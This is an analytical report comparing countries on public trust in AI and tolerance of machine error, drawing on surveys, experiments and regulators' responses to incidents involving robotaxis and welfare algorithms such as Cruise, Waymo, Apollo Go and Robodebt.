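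The contrast predates chatbots. In September 2017 the testing company TÜV Rheinland polled about 1,000 licensed drivers each in China, Germany and the United States. *TUV Rheinland Releases Wide-Ranging Study on Global Consumer Perception of Autonomous Vehicle* (2018) reports that 63% of the Chinese drivers believed driverless cars would make roads safer, compared with 34% in each of the other two countries. Nearly half of the Germans and Americans, but 24% of the Chinese, expected fully driverless cars to make roads more dangerous.

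### Why poorer countries might be more positive

In *WEIRD?*, Howell (2025) compared a 2023 survey of 31 countries with national statistics and found that people were less positive about AI in countries with higher average income and education and more developed democratic institutions. (The title is psychologists' acronym for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies.) Howell suggests that people in countries with weak institutions may prefer a precise algorithm to inconsistent or corrupt officials. She also suggests that regulation itself makes people in rich democracies wary, because a law about AI implies that AI needs regulating.

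Using the national averages from Gillespie and colleagues, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) found in *Democracy and AI Acceptance* that acceptance of AI was lower in more democratic countries. The relation held when they controlled for income, education, age and knowledge of AI, when they left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom. Their possible explanations include deference to authority and habit, since people used to opaque decisions may mind an opaque machine less. One could add that people in an authoritarian state may hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes, even in a survey.

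The effect is modest. In the fullest model, a country five points higher on the ten-point democracy index scores about 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on a seven-point attitude scale. For trust, as opposed to acceptance, the relation is no longer statistically significant.

The quality of existing services matters most for how much error people tolerate. Yankouskaya and colleagues cite research from poorer countries in which people were more willing to use health technology where human care was scarce or uneven. Suppose local doctors misdiagnose 20 patients in 100 in one country and 5 in another, and people in both want a machine to make at most half as many errors as their doctors. An AI that misdiagnoses 8 patients in 100 would be welcome in the first country and unacceptable in the second. People in the two countries would answer questions about an "AI doctor" very differently, even though they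 share the same relative threshold. None of these surveys measured the quality of local services, so this explanation remains largely untested. Dong and colleagues did compare fear with an index of the rule of law, which should matter if Howell is right about corrupt officials, but they found no significant correlation.

Exposure to AI is another possible explanation. In emerging economies, 80% of respondents used AI at least every few months, compared with 58% in advanced ones, and individuals who trust AI use it more. But people may use AI because they already trust it. Trust also fell in most of the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, even as the share of employees who said their organization used AI rose from 34% to 71%. In Brazil, the share of people who thought the benefits outweighed the risks dropped from 71% to 44%. The researchers think people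 learned about AI's limitations from experience, which would fit the experiments on algorithm aversion. Much else happened between the two surveys that could have affected trust, though, including the release of ChatGPT and the news coverage that followed.

Culture is the explanation people offer most readily for differences between countries, but it is also the hardest to confirm. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that people find rule-following machines more legitimate in "tight" cultures, which enforce their norms strictly. They note that researchers often describe Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China as tight. Dong and colleagues compared fear with cultural looseness, religiosity and several standard scores for national culture, among other indices, and found no significant correlation for any of the six jobs. However, with only 20 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to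 count as significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of culture. Ipsos suggests that excitement about AI might also depend on how people see their economic prospects.

### What a correlation between countries can establish

The correlations show that the emerging-economy pattern isn't due to just two or three unusual countries. They can also roughly predict where people will be suspicious of a new AI product. They can't identify the cause, because the possible causes are correlated with each other. Rich countries tend to be more democratic and to have older, better-educated populations and better hospitals. Kiss and Rosa-García's fullest model has eleven predictors for 47 countries, or about four countries per predictor, and they warn about this limit. Some of those predictors may also be results of trust, since people who like AI are more likely to take a course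 in it.

Relations between countries also may not hold between individuals. Howell found less positive views in countries with higher incomes and more education, but Gillespie and colleagues found that university graduates and people with higher incomes trusted AI more than other respondents did. For the same reason, the correlation with democracy does not show that a person who values democracy is less willing to trust a machine.

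People within a country also differ far more than countries do. The figures that Yankouskaya and colleagues report allow a rough calculation. In their model, lasting differences between people and between countries together make up 52% of the variance left after adjustment. The other 48% is variation in how one person answers about different roles, which this type of model fixes at 3.29. The variance between countries is 0.54, so the countries' share is

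0.54 ÷ (3.29 ÷ 0.48) ≈ 8%.

About 44% of the variance is therefore between people in the same country. For an AI doctor, the gap between men and women with otherwise average answers was 14.5 points, about half the adjusted gap between the most and least willing countries. The 8% of the variance between countries can still matter politically. When many people are near the line between "somewhat disagree" and "somewhat agree", a small shift in the average moves many of them across it, so a majority in one country may accept something that only a third of the public accepts in another.

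### Scales, translations and samples

Some of the variation between countries comes from differences in how people answer survey questions. In some places people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer offers, in others they use the ends of a scale freely, and in others they stay near the middle. All four statements about delegation described a willingness to use AI, so somebody who agrees with everything would count as willing to delegate all four roles. Yankouskaya and colleagues found that answers to the four statements largely reflected a single disposition, which they interpret as a general willingness to delegate. A general tendency to agree would produce much the same pattern.

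India and Saudi Arabia rank high on willingness to delegate to AI and trust in it, but they also reported the most fear, along with the United States. Japan reported little fear and little trust. This may be because Indians and Saudis choose high numbers for most questions and Japanese people choose low ones. That can't fully explain the results, because Chinese respondents reported high trust and low fear. People can also fear an AI judge and be happy to use a chatbot without contradicting themselves.

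Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing ranks within each country. Suppose people in one country give an AI judge a fear rating of 70 and an AI journalist 50, while people in another give them 60 and 40. The ten-point difference between the countries might come from how people use the rating scale, but both countries fear the judge more than the journalist. The finding that AI judges are among the most feared everywhere is therefore more reliable than the finding that Indians are more afraid than Turks. However, ranks omit the level of fear, which a committee needs to set a threshold.

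Scoring also affects how countries compare. Gillespie and colleagues offered a neutral option and counted only people above it as willing to trust, so a country whose people favour the middle of the scale will look distrustful. The four-point scale for delegation had no neutral option, so everyone had to take a side.

All three teams had their questions translated and then translated back into English to catch errors. Back-translation can show that a word has the right dictionary meaning, but not whether the local words for "afraid" or "somewhat willing" are equally strong, or whether "trust" in a machine suggests accuracy in one language and good faith in another. Yankouskaya and colleagues recommend giving respondents in every country the same short scenarios, which would at least reduce differences in what they imagine.

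Recruiting online probably biases the comparison between rich and poor countries more than any of this. Gillespie and colleagues matched their samples to national statistics on age, gender and region, but not on internet access, and 51% of their respondents had a university education. In Nigeria, 92% of the sample used AI at least every few months, which can hardly be true of all adults when many are still offline. An online panel covers most kinds of people in Finland, but in Nigeria it covers mainly the connected and better educated, who tend to trust AI more. The method therefore exaggerates the gap between emerging and advanced economies by an unknown amount. Gillespie and colleagues report that the gap remains after controlling for age and education, but statistical controls cannot make up for the missing answers of people the survey could not reach.

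Interviews at home avoid this problem. Kaszas and Roberts (2023), in *Comfort with varying levels of human supervision in self-driving cars*, used a 2019 European Commission survey in which interviewers visited 27,565 people across the EU. People were less comfortable with a self-driving car when it had less outside human supervision, and the size of the drop differed between countries. Attitudes also varied considerably between countries and between individuals. Online panels therefore don't fully explain the national differences, though the survey covers mostly rich countries and doesn't measure the gap with Nigeria or India.

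### Trust and tolerated error

Someone deciding whether to let an AI diagnose them is comparing two quantities, the number of errors they expect and the largest number they would accept. If nothing else mattered, they would agree whenever

expected errors ≤ tolerated errors.

A survey question about delegating to a machine shows only whether respondents expect more or fewer errors than they would accept. For example, a hypothetical respondent who expects an AI doctor to misdiagnose 2 patients in 100 and would accept 3 agrees to use it, while another who expects 10 and would accept 8 refuses. The survey records the first as more accepting, although the second tolerates more than twice as many errors. A country full of people like the first would appear highly trusting.

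The surveys seem to measure mostly how well people expect machines to work, rather than how much error they would tolerate. Gillespie and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system because of positive expectations about how it will work, including its accuracy. In Egypt, 83% of respondents believed that AI systems are accurate and provide a helpful service, while in Finland only half agreed that they are helpful. The Chinese drivers in TÜV Rheinland's survey likewise expected fewer accidents, but the survey did not ask whether they would tolerate more.

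Trust also seems to depend on the belief that somebody is keeping errors down. Gillespie and colleagues found that confidence in institutions and existing safeguards had the strongest influence on trust, and that people in emerging economies were more likely to think current safeguards adequate. Four in five respondents said they would trust an AI system more with assurances such as reliability monitoring, and most people in almost every country wanted AI to be regulated. These answers do not suggest that respondents have accepted a higher error rate.

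In medicine, too, people can trust AI without being willing to delegate to it. Healthcare was the most trusted use of AI in 42 of the 47 countries, but in the 35-country survey, doctor was the role people were least willing to hand over to AI. The likely reason is that "AI in healthcare" suggests a tool that a doctor uses, while an "AI generated doctor" suggests a replacement for the doctor. A regulator could not use the first result to justify autonomous diagnosis, because it measured trust in AI in healthcare, not willingness to replace a doctor.

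China and South Korea are the only pair of countries with survey data on both trust in AI and tolerance of machine error, and the results suggest that more trust doesn't mean more tolerance. More than 60% of Chinese respondents were willing to trust AI, compared with less than half of South Koreans. But in the surveys that asked for a number, the Chinese accepted fewer deaths from self-driving cars than South Koreans did. The comparison is rough because the samples are several years apart, the Chinese sample in the driving survey came from a single city, and two countries can't establish a rule.

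The German survey of credit scoring and similar tasks is consistent with this for individuals, since people who expected more errors also accepted more. If that held across countries, sceptical publics would tolerate more error. The questions on trust, fear and delegation gave no error rate, so each respondent had to imagine one. Researchers could isolate tolerance by telling people in every country the same error rate before asking whether they would use the system.

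## Experiments comparing countries

In an experiment, everyone can read about the same crash or rejected benefit claim, while a randomly chosen half are told that a machine was responsible. The difference between the two halves' ratings measures how much more harshly people in a country judge the machine. Comparing the halves also cancels out some national habits of answering, such as choosing low numbers for everything.

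Comparing that gap between countries is harder because researchers can't assign nationality at random. With groups of equal size, detecting a difference between two countries' gaps also takes about four times as many participants as detecting a single gap of the same size.

### Advice from a person or a machine

The largest of these experiments tested reliance on AI in a military task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples were representative, except that in Russia and China they covered only urban adults. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a suggestion,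 which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The suggestion came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the source either had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They must have followed contrary advice more often than that, since advice that agreed with their first answer gave them no reason to switch. They switched most for the human when the adviser was fully trained, but more for the AI when the adviser was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn think this suggests that the public has different thresholds of error for people and machines. But participants never learned either adviser's error rate, so they may instead have expected a half-trained algorithm to be right more often than a half-trained analyst.

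Familiarity with AI also mattered. The predicted chance of switching in response to the AI's advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. All these figures pool the nine countries. The statistical model gave each country its own baseline to keep national differences from distorting the other results, but Horowitz and Kahn report no results country by country. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether Swedes follow a machine's advice more readily than Russians do. It does suggest that they might differ if people in one country have more experience of AI.

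A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), points to training as another reason. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country sample, using the same task. The cadets were less prone to rely on the algorithm too much or dismiss it too quickly. The researchers think military education helped but say they can't prove it. West Point also selects its students, and the comparison group came from nine countries, so the effects of training, selection and nationality are hard to separate.

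*Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues, 2025) covered more countries with far fewer people. The researchers analysed answers from 1,921 volunteers in 20 countries, recruited through social media. The American sample had more than 300 people, the Colombian 24 and the Turkish 13. Participants read about algorithms in 12 situations, half with low stakes (such as recommending a restaurant) and half with high stakes (such as controlling a self-driving car's brakes). They rated how likely they were to trust and recommend each algorithm.

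Trust was slightly but significantly lower in Japan, Britain and the United States. On a scale from 0 to 5, the model predicts 1.23 for Japan and 1.46 for an otherwise similar person in the reference group. The confidence intervals for the 20 countries overlap so much that Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues treat the result as a ranking and don't claim that any two countries differ. They also note that choosing a restaurant may matter more in some cultures than in others, in which case participants weren't all judging the same stakes.

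The clearest finding is that individuals who scored higher on a statistics test trusted algorithms more when the stakes were low and less when they were high. Two countries could therefore rank differently depending on whether researchers sampled university students or the general public. The experiment also did not compare the algorithm with a human decision-maker, so low trust in Japan need not mean algorithm aversion. Japanese participants might have been just as doubtful about a human recruiter.

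*From OECD to India* did include that comparison. Participants from countries in the OECD, an organization of mostly rich economies, considered human experts less capable than AI but more morally trustworthy and more responsible. Indian participants trusted the human experts more than the AI and held the two equally responsible. In international surveys, India ranks among the countries most willing to trust AI. The two results are compatible, since someone can trust a machine a good deal and a human expert even more, but a high ranking for trust in AI evidently doesn't mean that people prefer the machine. (The OECD group is also a poor stand-in for "the West", because the organization's members include Japan, South Korea, Mexico and Turkey.)

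### Blame for robots in the United States and Japan

Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, used a version of the trolley problem. A train with no brakes is about to crash and kill four miners. A repairman, or an advanced repair robot, can save them by diverting it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. Participants said whether diverting the train was morally permissible. They then learned what the repairman or robot had decided and rated on a slider how much blame he or it deserved.

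Earlier American experiments had found that people blame a robot more than a human for refusing to intervene, but blame the two about equally for intervening. In the first new experiment, 503 Japanese adults showed much the same pattern. The robot received an average of 30.4 points of blame for refusing and the human 22.0, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. For intervening, the robot received 36.3 and the human 38.3. The test of whether the robot's extra blame was specific to refusing fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

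The team ran the second experiment in both countries at the same time, using a harsher dilemma in which saving the four miners meant opening a chute and dropping a worker to his death. The analysis included 712 Japanese students and 422 Americans from an online labour market. Averaged over both countries, participants gave the robot 23.7 points of blame for refusing to act and the human 14.3. The Americans assigned more blame overall (36.5 points) than the Japanese (26.6), but the extra blame for a robot that refused did not differ significantly between the two countries.

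Komatsu and colleagues conclude that this asymmetry is similar in both cultures. Their best evidence comes from participants who had said intervening was permissible and then learned that the robot or repairman had refused to intervene. In this group, the robot's penalty was just under 17 points in each country.

The evidence from the full samples is weaker. The penalty was 0.42 standard deviations in Japan and 0.24 in the United States, where it wasn't statistically significant. If about half of each sample read that the agent refused, a rough 95% interval for the difference between the countries runs from −0.16 to 0.52, so the Japanese penalty could be slightly smaller than the American one or much larger. An earlier Japanese study by Komatsu didn't find the American pattern, but differences in method make the results hard to compare.

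The team also excluded participants who rejected the robot as a target of moral judgement, for example because it was "just a robot". This removed 19% of the Japanese and 25% of the Americans who had read about a robot, but nobody who had read about a human, so the two groups in each country were no longer strictly random halves. People who think it makes no sense to blame a robot would probably have given it little blame, so excluding them may have exaggerated the robot's penalty, more so in the American sample.

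The experiment also doesn't directly measure how much error people tolerate. The robot makes a deliberate choice that many people would defend, rather than malfunctioning or misreading a signal, so a participant's blame for that choice doesn't show how often they think a repair robot may fail.

### Blame for self-driving crashes in China and South Korea

Two experiments on crashes are closer to an ordinary machine error. *Human and machine drivers* presented 1,657 people in China and South Korea with hypothetical crashes. These were modelled on a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car hit a pedestrian after both its software and its distracted human driver failed. In the hypothetical crashes, the human was a supervisor, a backup driver or merely a passenger. The more of the driving the machine did, the less responsibility participants assigned to the human, partly because they thought the human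 had less control. This held in both countries and for both more and less serious crashes.

*Not in Control, but Liable?* examined how Chinese and South Korean participants assign responsibility when a car injures a pedestrian and its occupant could not have prevented it. The occupant was the owner of a fully automated private car, a passenger in a driverless taxi, or a passenger in an ordinary taxi. Participants from both countries assigned more responsibility to the occupants of the driverless cars than to the ordinary taxi passenger. They did not think the occupants of driverless cars had more control, so they must have had another reason for holding them more responsible.

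The crash experiments show no sign of a divide like the one in the surveys of acceptable death rates, where South Koreans accepted more deaths from self-driving cars than Chinese respondents did. But the experiments measured how people assign blame, not how many deaths they would tolerate, so a shared pattern of blame would be more useful for setting one liability rule for both countries than for setting a single limit on deaths.

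### Faster welfare decisions for more mistakes

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked directly how much error people would accept in return for faster decisions on benefit claims. Participants compared a public servant with an AI program that would be faster but wrongly reject more claims. They rated each combination of speed and error from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

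| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Participants answering for themselves | 506 | 739 |
| Share currently claiming benefits | 21% | 47% |
| Wait for a public servant's decision | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Time the AI saved | 1–6 weeks | 0–3 weeks |
| Extra false rejections by the AI | 5–30% | 0–20% |
| Extra false rejections that offset one week saved | 2.4 points | 5 points |

The last row means that making the AI a week faster and 2.4 points less accurate left Americans' average rating of it about the same. It doesn't mean that they approved of the AI.

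It is tempting to conclude that the British tolerate twice as much error. But a week was an eighth of the American wait and a quarter of the British one. Dividing the accepted loss of accuracy by the percentage of the wait saved gives

United States: 2.4 ÷ 12.5 = 0.19 points for each 1% of the wait

Britain: 5 ÷ 25 = 0.20 points for each 1% of the wait.

By this measure the countries hardly differ. The match could be a coincidence, since the samples and the ranges of options also differed, and the British participants answered about Universal Credit while the Americans answered about an unnamed benefit. Still, it shows how easy it is to mistake an effect of a questionnaire's scale for a national trait.

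Dong and colleagues ran a third study, which used percentages throughout, with 800 Americans, half of whom answered for themselves. Each 1% cut in the wait was worth a 0.2% increase in false rejections. Halving a wait of 40 working days was therefore worth about "10% more" false rejections, which participants read meant a rise from 30% to 33%, a fairly small concession.

The difference between benefit claimants and non-claimants was more consistent than any difference between countries. Claimants were less willing to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points in the United States and 5.7 in Britain. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness, and in Britain they did so even when offered money for correct guesses. A government that set its tolerated error from a national average would mostly be using the preferences of people whom the errors do not affect.

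The British study also included a strict test of algorithm aversion, in which the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant. The average rating was 45.4, slightly but significantly on the human side of the midpoint. The American study has no equivalent figure, because its AI was always less accurate than the public servant. In the British study, telling participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant made no detectable difference to their ratings.

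### Which algorithm to prohibit

The third welfare study used a *conjoint design*, a method borrowed from marketing. Participants choose between two options, each with several features. Because the researchers set each feature independently at random, they can estimate how much each one affects the choice, averaged over all the others. For example, if people would ban 60% of the algorithms that discriminate and 45% of those that don't, the effect of discrimination is 15 percentage points. Participants never have to put a number on how much discrimination matters, which many people would find hard.

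*Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) used this design in 2019 with 932 people in Germany, Britain, Chile, China and India. Each person saw five pairs of algorithms and chose one algorithm from each pair to prohibit. The algorithms varied in seven ways, including their effect on jobs, how they handled personal data and whether they discriminated. The table shows how much four features changed the chance of prohibition, in percentage points. Brackets mark effects that weren't significant at the 5% level.

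| Feature | Germany | Britain | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of unemployment for people like the respondent | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | (−7) |
| Collects data without consent | +22 | +14 | (−3) | (+9) | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | (+4) | (+2) |

(The Indian figure for unemployment refers to a "somewhat high" risk.)

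Respondents in every country were more likely to prohibit algorithms that threatened their jobs. They were also less likely to prohibit those that created new jobs, though the evidence for this was weaker in India. Countries differed more on privacy and discrimination. The effect of collecting data without consent was 14 points larger in Germany than in India and 13 points larger than in China, and both differences were statistically significant. Ehret infers that European views on restricting AI may have less support elsewhere.

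None of the seven features was an error rate. The results show which harms people object to, and a German who would ban an algorithm for taking data without permission might still tolerate many errors. The forced choice also can't reveal whether some countries are more tolerant overall, because respondents had to prohibit exactly one algorithm in each pair, which fixed the prohibition rate at 50% in every country. Ehret also asked for separate approval ratings, which could reveal such a difference, but used them mainly to check the effects of the features, which were similar to those in the forced choice.

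The samples average fewer than 200 people per country, which is small for a comparison of five countries. All came from online panels that people choose to join. The Indian participants were mostly urban, educated men, with an average age of about 28, while the Chilean average was 47. Demographic data for the Chinese sample are missing. A younger, more male sample might care less about privacy in any country, which would look like an Indian trait in these results.

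### Cooperation with machines for real payoffs

So far, participants have mostly judged imaginary machines, with nothing at stake for themselves. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) instead had people in Japan and the United States play two classic economic games, in which each player chooses between self-interest and mutual benefit. In a typical game of this kind (the amounts are invented), two players who cooperate get $6 each and two who refuse get $2 each. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets $10. Someone who expects a cooperative partner can therefore gain an extra $4 by exploiting them.

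Americans cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with humans. Japanese participants cooperated with both about equally.

Distrust of the machine probably doesn't explain the American result. An earlier study, *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), found that people expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans but cooperated with them less, and only when they gained by doing so. They felt guilty about exploiting a human but not about exploiting an AI. The later study also attributes the national difference to guilt, which Japanese participants seem to feel equally towards people and machines.

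In a statement from LMU Munich, Karpus suggests that if the Japanese treat robots with as much respect as people, driverless taxis might succeed in Tokyo long before Berlin, London or New York. The experiment gives little support for that prediction, because it measured how people treat machines, not whether they accept machines' errors. The artificial agent did nothing wrong, and only the participant could cause harm. Such results may help predict whether drivers will cut in front of a cautious robotaxi because they know it will brake. But a Tokyo resident who would never do that could still want the taxis off the road after one injured a child.

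### Nationality and culture

A difference between nationalities, such as the gap between Japanese and American participants, may have causes other than culture. Culture here means what people learn from those around them, including beliefs about what robots are and norms about how to treat strangers. The two groups also live under different laws, use different hospitals and have different experience of machines, and researchers have often recruited them differently. In the second robot experiment, the Japanese students had an average age of 21 and took part as coursework, while the Americans averaged 37 and took part through an online labour market.

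To support a cultural explanation, researchers need to measure the belief or norm in each participant and check that it correlates with the reaction within each country. They can then test whether the gap between countries shrinks when they compare people who hold the belief equally strongly. If the gap fell from 10 points to 4, the belief would statistically account for 6 points, although something related to it might be the real cause.

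Komatsu and colleagues partly tested this explanation by measuring how participants saw robots, and the results didn't support it. On ten-point scales, Japanese participants rated robots as more trustworthy than Americans did (6.5 against 6.0) and more capable of feelings such as fear, joy and pain (3.5 against 2.2). None of these perceptions explained why the Japanese were less likely to reject a robot as a target of blame, or why they were more willing to let one intervene.

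The team had predicted that second difference from "relational mobility", how easily people form new relationships and leave old ones. Mobility is lower in Japan, which may make sacrificing a person less acceptable there, but this should matter less when a robot makes the choice. The prediction failed in the first experiment, where the Japanese preference for the robot intervening was about the same size as in older American data. The second experiment fit the prediction: 51% of the Japanese thought the robot could permissibly open the chute and 40% thought the human could, while Americans made no such distinction (55% and 57%). However, the researchers took relational mobility from earlier work and didn't measure it in their participants.

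Ehret inferred the cultural explanation from participants' nationality, drawing on a theory that people in richer societies give more weight to values such as privacy and less to material security. The German and British results fit the theory loosely, but German participants reacted more strongly than British ones to privacy violations and discrimination, even though Britain scores higher on the index of such values. Ehret mentions discomfort with uncertainty, on which Germany ranks high, as another possibility. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it covered only five countries and didn't measure participants' values or their discomfort with uncertainty.

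Guilt is a more promising explanation for the cooperation games, because researchers can ask each player about it. But it would not explain why Japanese players feel guilty about exploiting a machine. Japan's tradition of animism, in which objects can have spirits, is an obvious possible reason, but to support it, researchers would need to show that players with more animist beliefs feel more guilt.

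Some explanations have little to do with culture in this sense. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) surveyed people in Britain and Japan for *Support for AI in Public Administration* and found that in both countries, those who trusted their government were more willing to accept AI in its offices. A change of government or a scandal could alter that trust within a year. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) describes the influence of culture on trust as poorly understood and recommends using the same measures everywhere and repeating studies across cultures. It would also help to compare groups that share institutions but not a language or traditions, such as French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss, because differences in national law couldn't explain a gap between them.

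The results for Japan show that nationality alone can be a poor guide to how people respond to machines. In the 20-country experiment, Japanese participants trusted algorithms slightly less than most. In another, they blamed a reluctant robot more than a reluctant human, much as Americans did. In a third, they treated artificial partners better than Americans did. Any one of these experiments, read alone, could give a misleading picture of Japanese attitudes to machines.

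Across these experiments, similarities between countries appear more consistently than differences. Japanese and American participants penalized a robot for failing to act, Chinese and South Korean participants blamed the occupants of driverless cars, and welfare claimants in Britain and the United States were warier of AI than other people were. Countries may differ on privacy, permissibility and cooperation, but none of these is a difference in how much error people tolerate. The only experiment here that measured how heavily people in two countries weighed extra mistakes found a twofold gap, which nearly disappears after accounting for the length of the wait.

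## Reactions to machine errors in deployed systems

When a machine already in use makes a serious mistake, a government has to decide whether to stop it. Governments reacted very differently in the six cases below. Those differences are poor evidence of how much error each public tolerates, although the decisions seem to reveal preferences that surveys can't, since stopping a machine has drawbacks.

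| Case | Harm | Human benchmark | Suspension | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise driverless taxis, California, 2023 | One pedestrian seriously injured | Company figure: 54% fewer collisions | Never lifted | Owner closed the business |
| Waymo driverless taxis on freeways, United States, 2026 | No injuries reported in November | Company figure: 82% fewer injury crashes | About two months, then again from November | Over half a million rides a week on other roads |
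| Apollo Go driverless taxis, Wuhan, 2026 | Stranded passengers, rear-end collisions | Company claim: ten times as safe | About four months | Partial return in Wuhan, growth elsewhere |
| Xiaomi SU7 driver assistance, China, 2025 | Three deaths | None given | None | Weekly car deliveries fell by 28% |
| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 | Hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts | None given | Permanent | Data matching continued under other rules |
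| Childcare benefits, Netherlands, to 2019 | Tens of thousands of families wrongly pursued | None given | Risk model withdrawn | Benefits continued |

### Driverless taxis in California

According to the California DMV's *GM Cruise order of suspension driverless testing* (2023), a car hit a pedestrian on a San Francisco crossing on 2 October 2023, and she fell into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi also hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath. Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise's robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023) reported that it dragged her 20 feet. Cruise didn't cause the first collision, but pulling over was a software error.

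Three weeks later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) indefinitely suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service. It cited safety concerns and said Cruise had not disclosed full details of the collision, according to KQED's *California DMV pumps the brakes on Cruise driverless taxis in San Francisco*. Cruise stopped its driverless rides nationwide within days, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

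Cruise's collision figure came from its own analysis of its first million driverless miles. The DMV didn't need to dispute that figure, because one of the rules it relied on applies when the agency decides, from the cars' performance, that they are "not safe for the public's operation", as CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis* reported. That wording sets no absolute or relative threshold.

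The same agency acted against Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, over incidents in which nobody was hurt. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its other markets.

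The DMV's November ban was Waymo's second stop of the year. Waymo had already found at least 13 cases of its cars entering closed freeway sections (The American Bazaar, *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones*, 2026). Some cars failed to detect the closure signs, while others prioritized avoiding another hazard. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May, recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and began restoring the rides in late July (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). The DMV cited the failure of those corrections as a reason for the ban. Federal regulators are also investigating whether a Waymo update stopped its cars from illegally passing school buses (International Business Times, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*, 2026).

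Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than comparable human drivers would have had. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer of MIT, who warns that the software has changed since many of those miles were driven. Even if the figures are right, the DMV's ban could still be justified, because a fleet with a low average crash rate can be dangerous to people repairing a freeway, and the DMV restricted only the roads where that danger arose.

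The severity of the injury doesn't predict the reaction very well either. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The sequence began much like the Cruise case and ended worse, yet Waymo was still carrying passengers on ordinary streets in November. Texas has different regulators, though, and a car makes no obvious error when someone is knocked into it.

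### A mass stall in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go driverless taxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Police reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. But Ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026) reports that some drivers rear-ended the stopped cars and at least one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. It attributes the stall to a lost connection with Baidu's servers, which triggered a rule that made the cars stop where they were. Neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause by late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

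Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the next day. Regulators also stopped issuing new driverless licences across the country, according to unnamed sources cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* noted that Reuters couldn't immediately verify the freeze. Regulators resumed issuing licences in some cities by July, after an industry-wide review. In early August people could again hail the taxis in three Wuhan districts, according to Ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

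Elsewhere the industry kept growing. Pony.ai, a competitor, added 250 vehicles in about two months and had 1,700 by late May, according to Caixin Global's *China robotaxi firms expand fleets despite regulatory pause* (2026). Apollo Go's driverless orders in Shenzhen rose by about 170% between the second and third quarters, but 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) points out that Baidu didn't disclose how many cars it had there. The increase could come from more cars rather than from the public forgiving the company and becoming more willing to ride.

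Some people in Wuhan wanted the robotaxis back. A ten-kilometre trip had cost 4 to 16 yuan, compared with 18 to 30 in an ordinary taxi, according to 王 (2026) in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*. One passenger, who had been stranded and received only a half-price voucher, was wary of their return. A local driver thought traffic flowed better without them. These are anecdotes, but they show why a city-wide suspension shouldn't be taken as evidence of what residents in general think.

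Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said in November that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times as good as that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Even if that is true of crashes, it is the wrong benchmark for stalls, because a fault in a shared server can stop a hundred robotaxis at once, a risk that human drivers don't pose.

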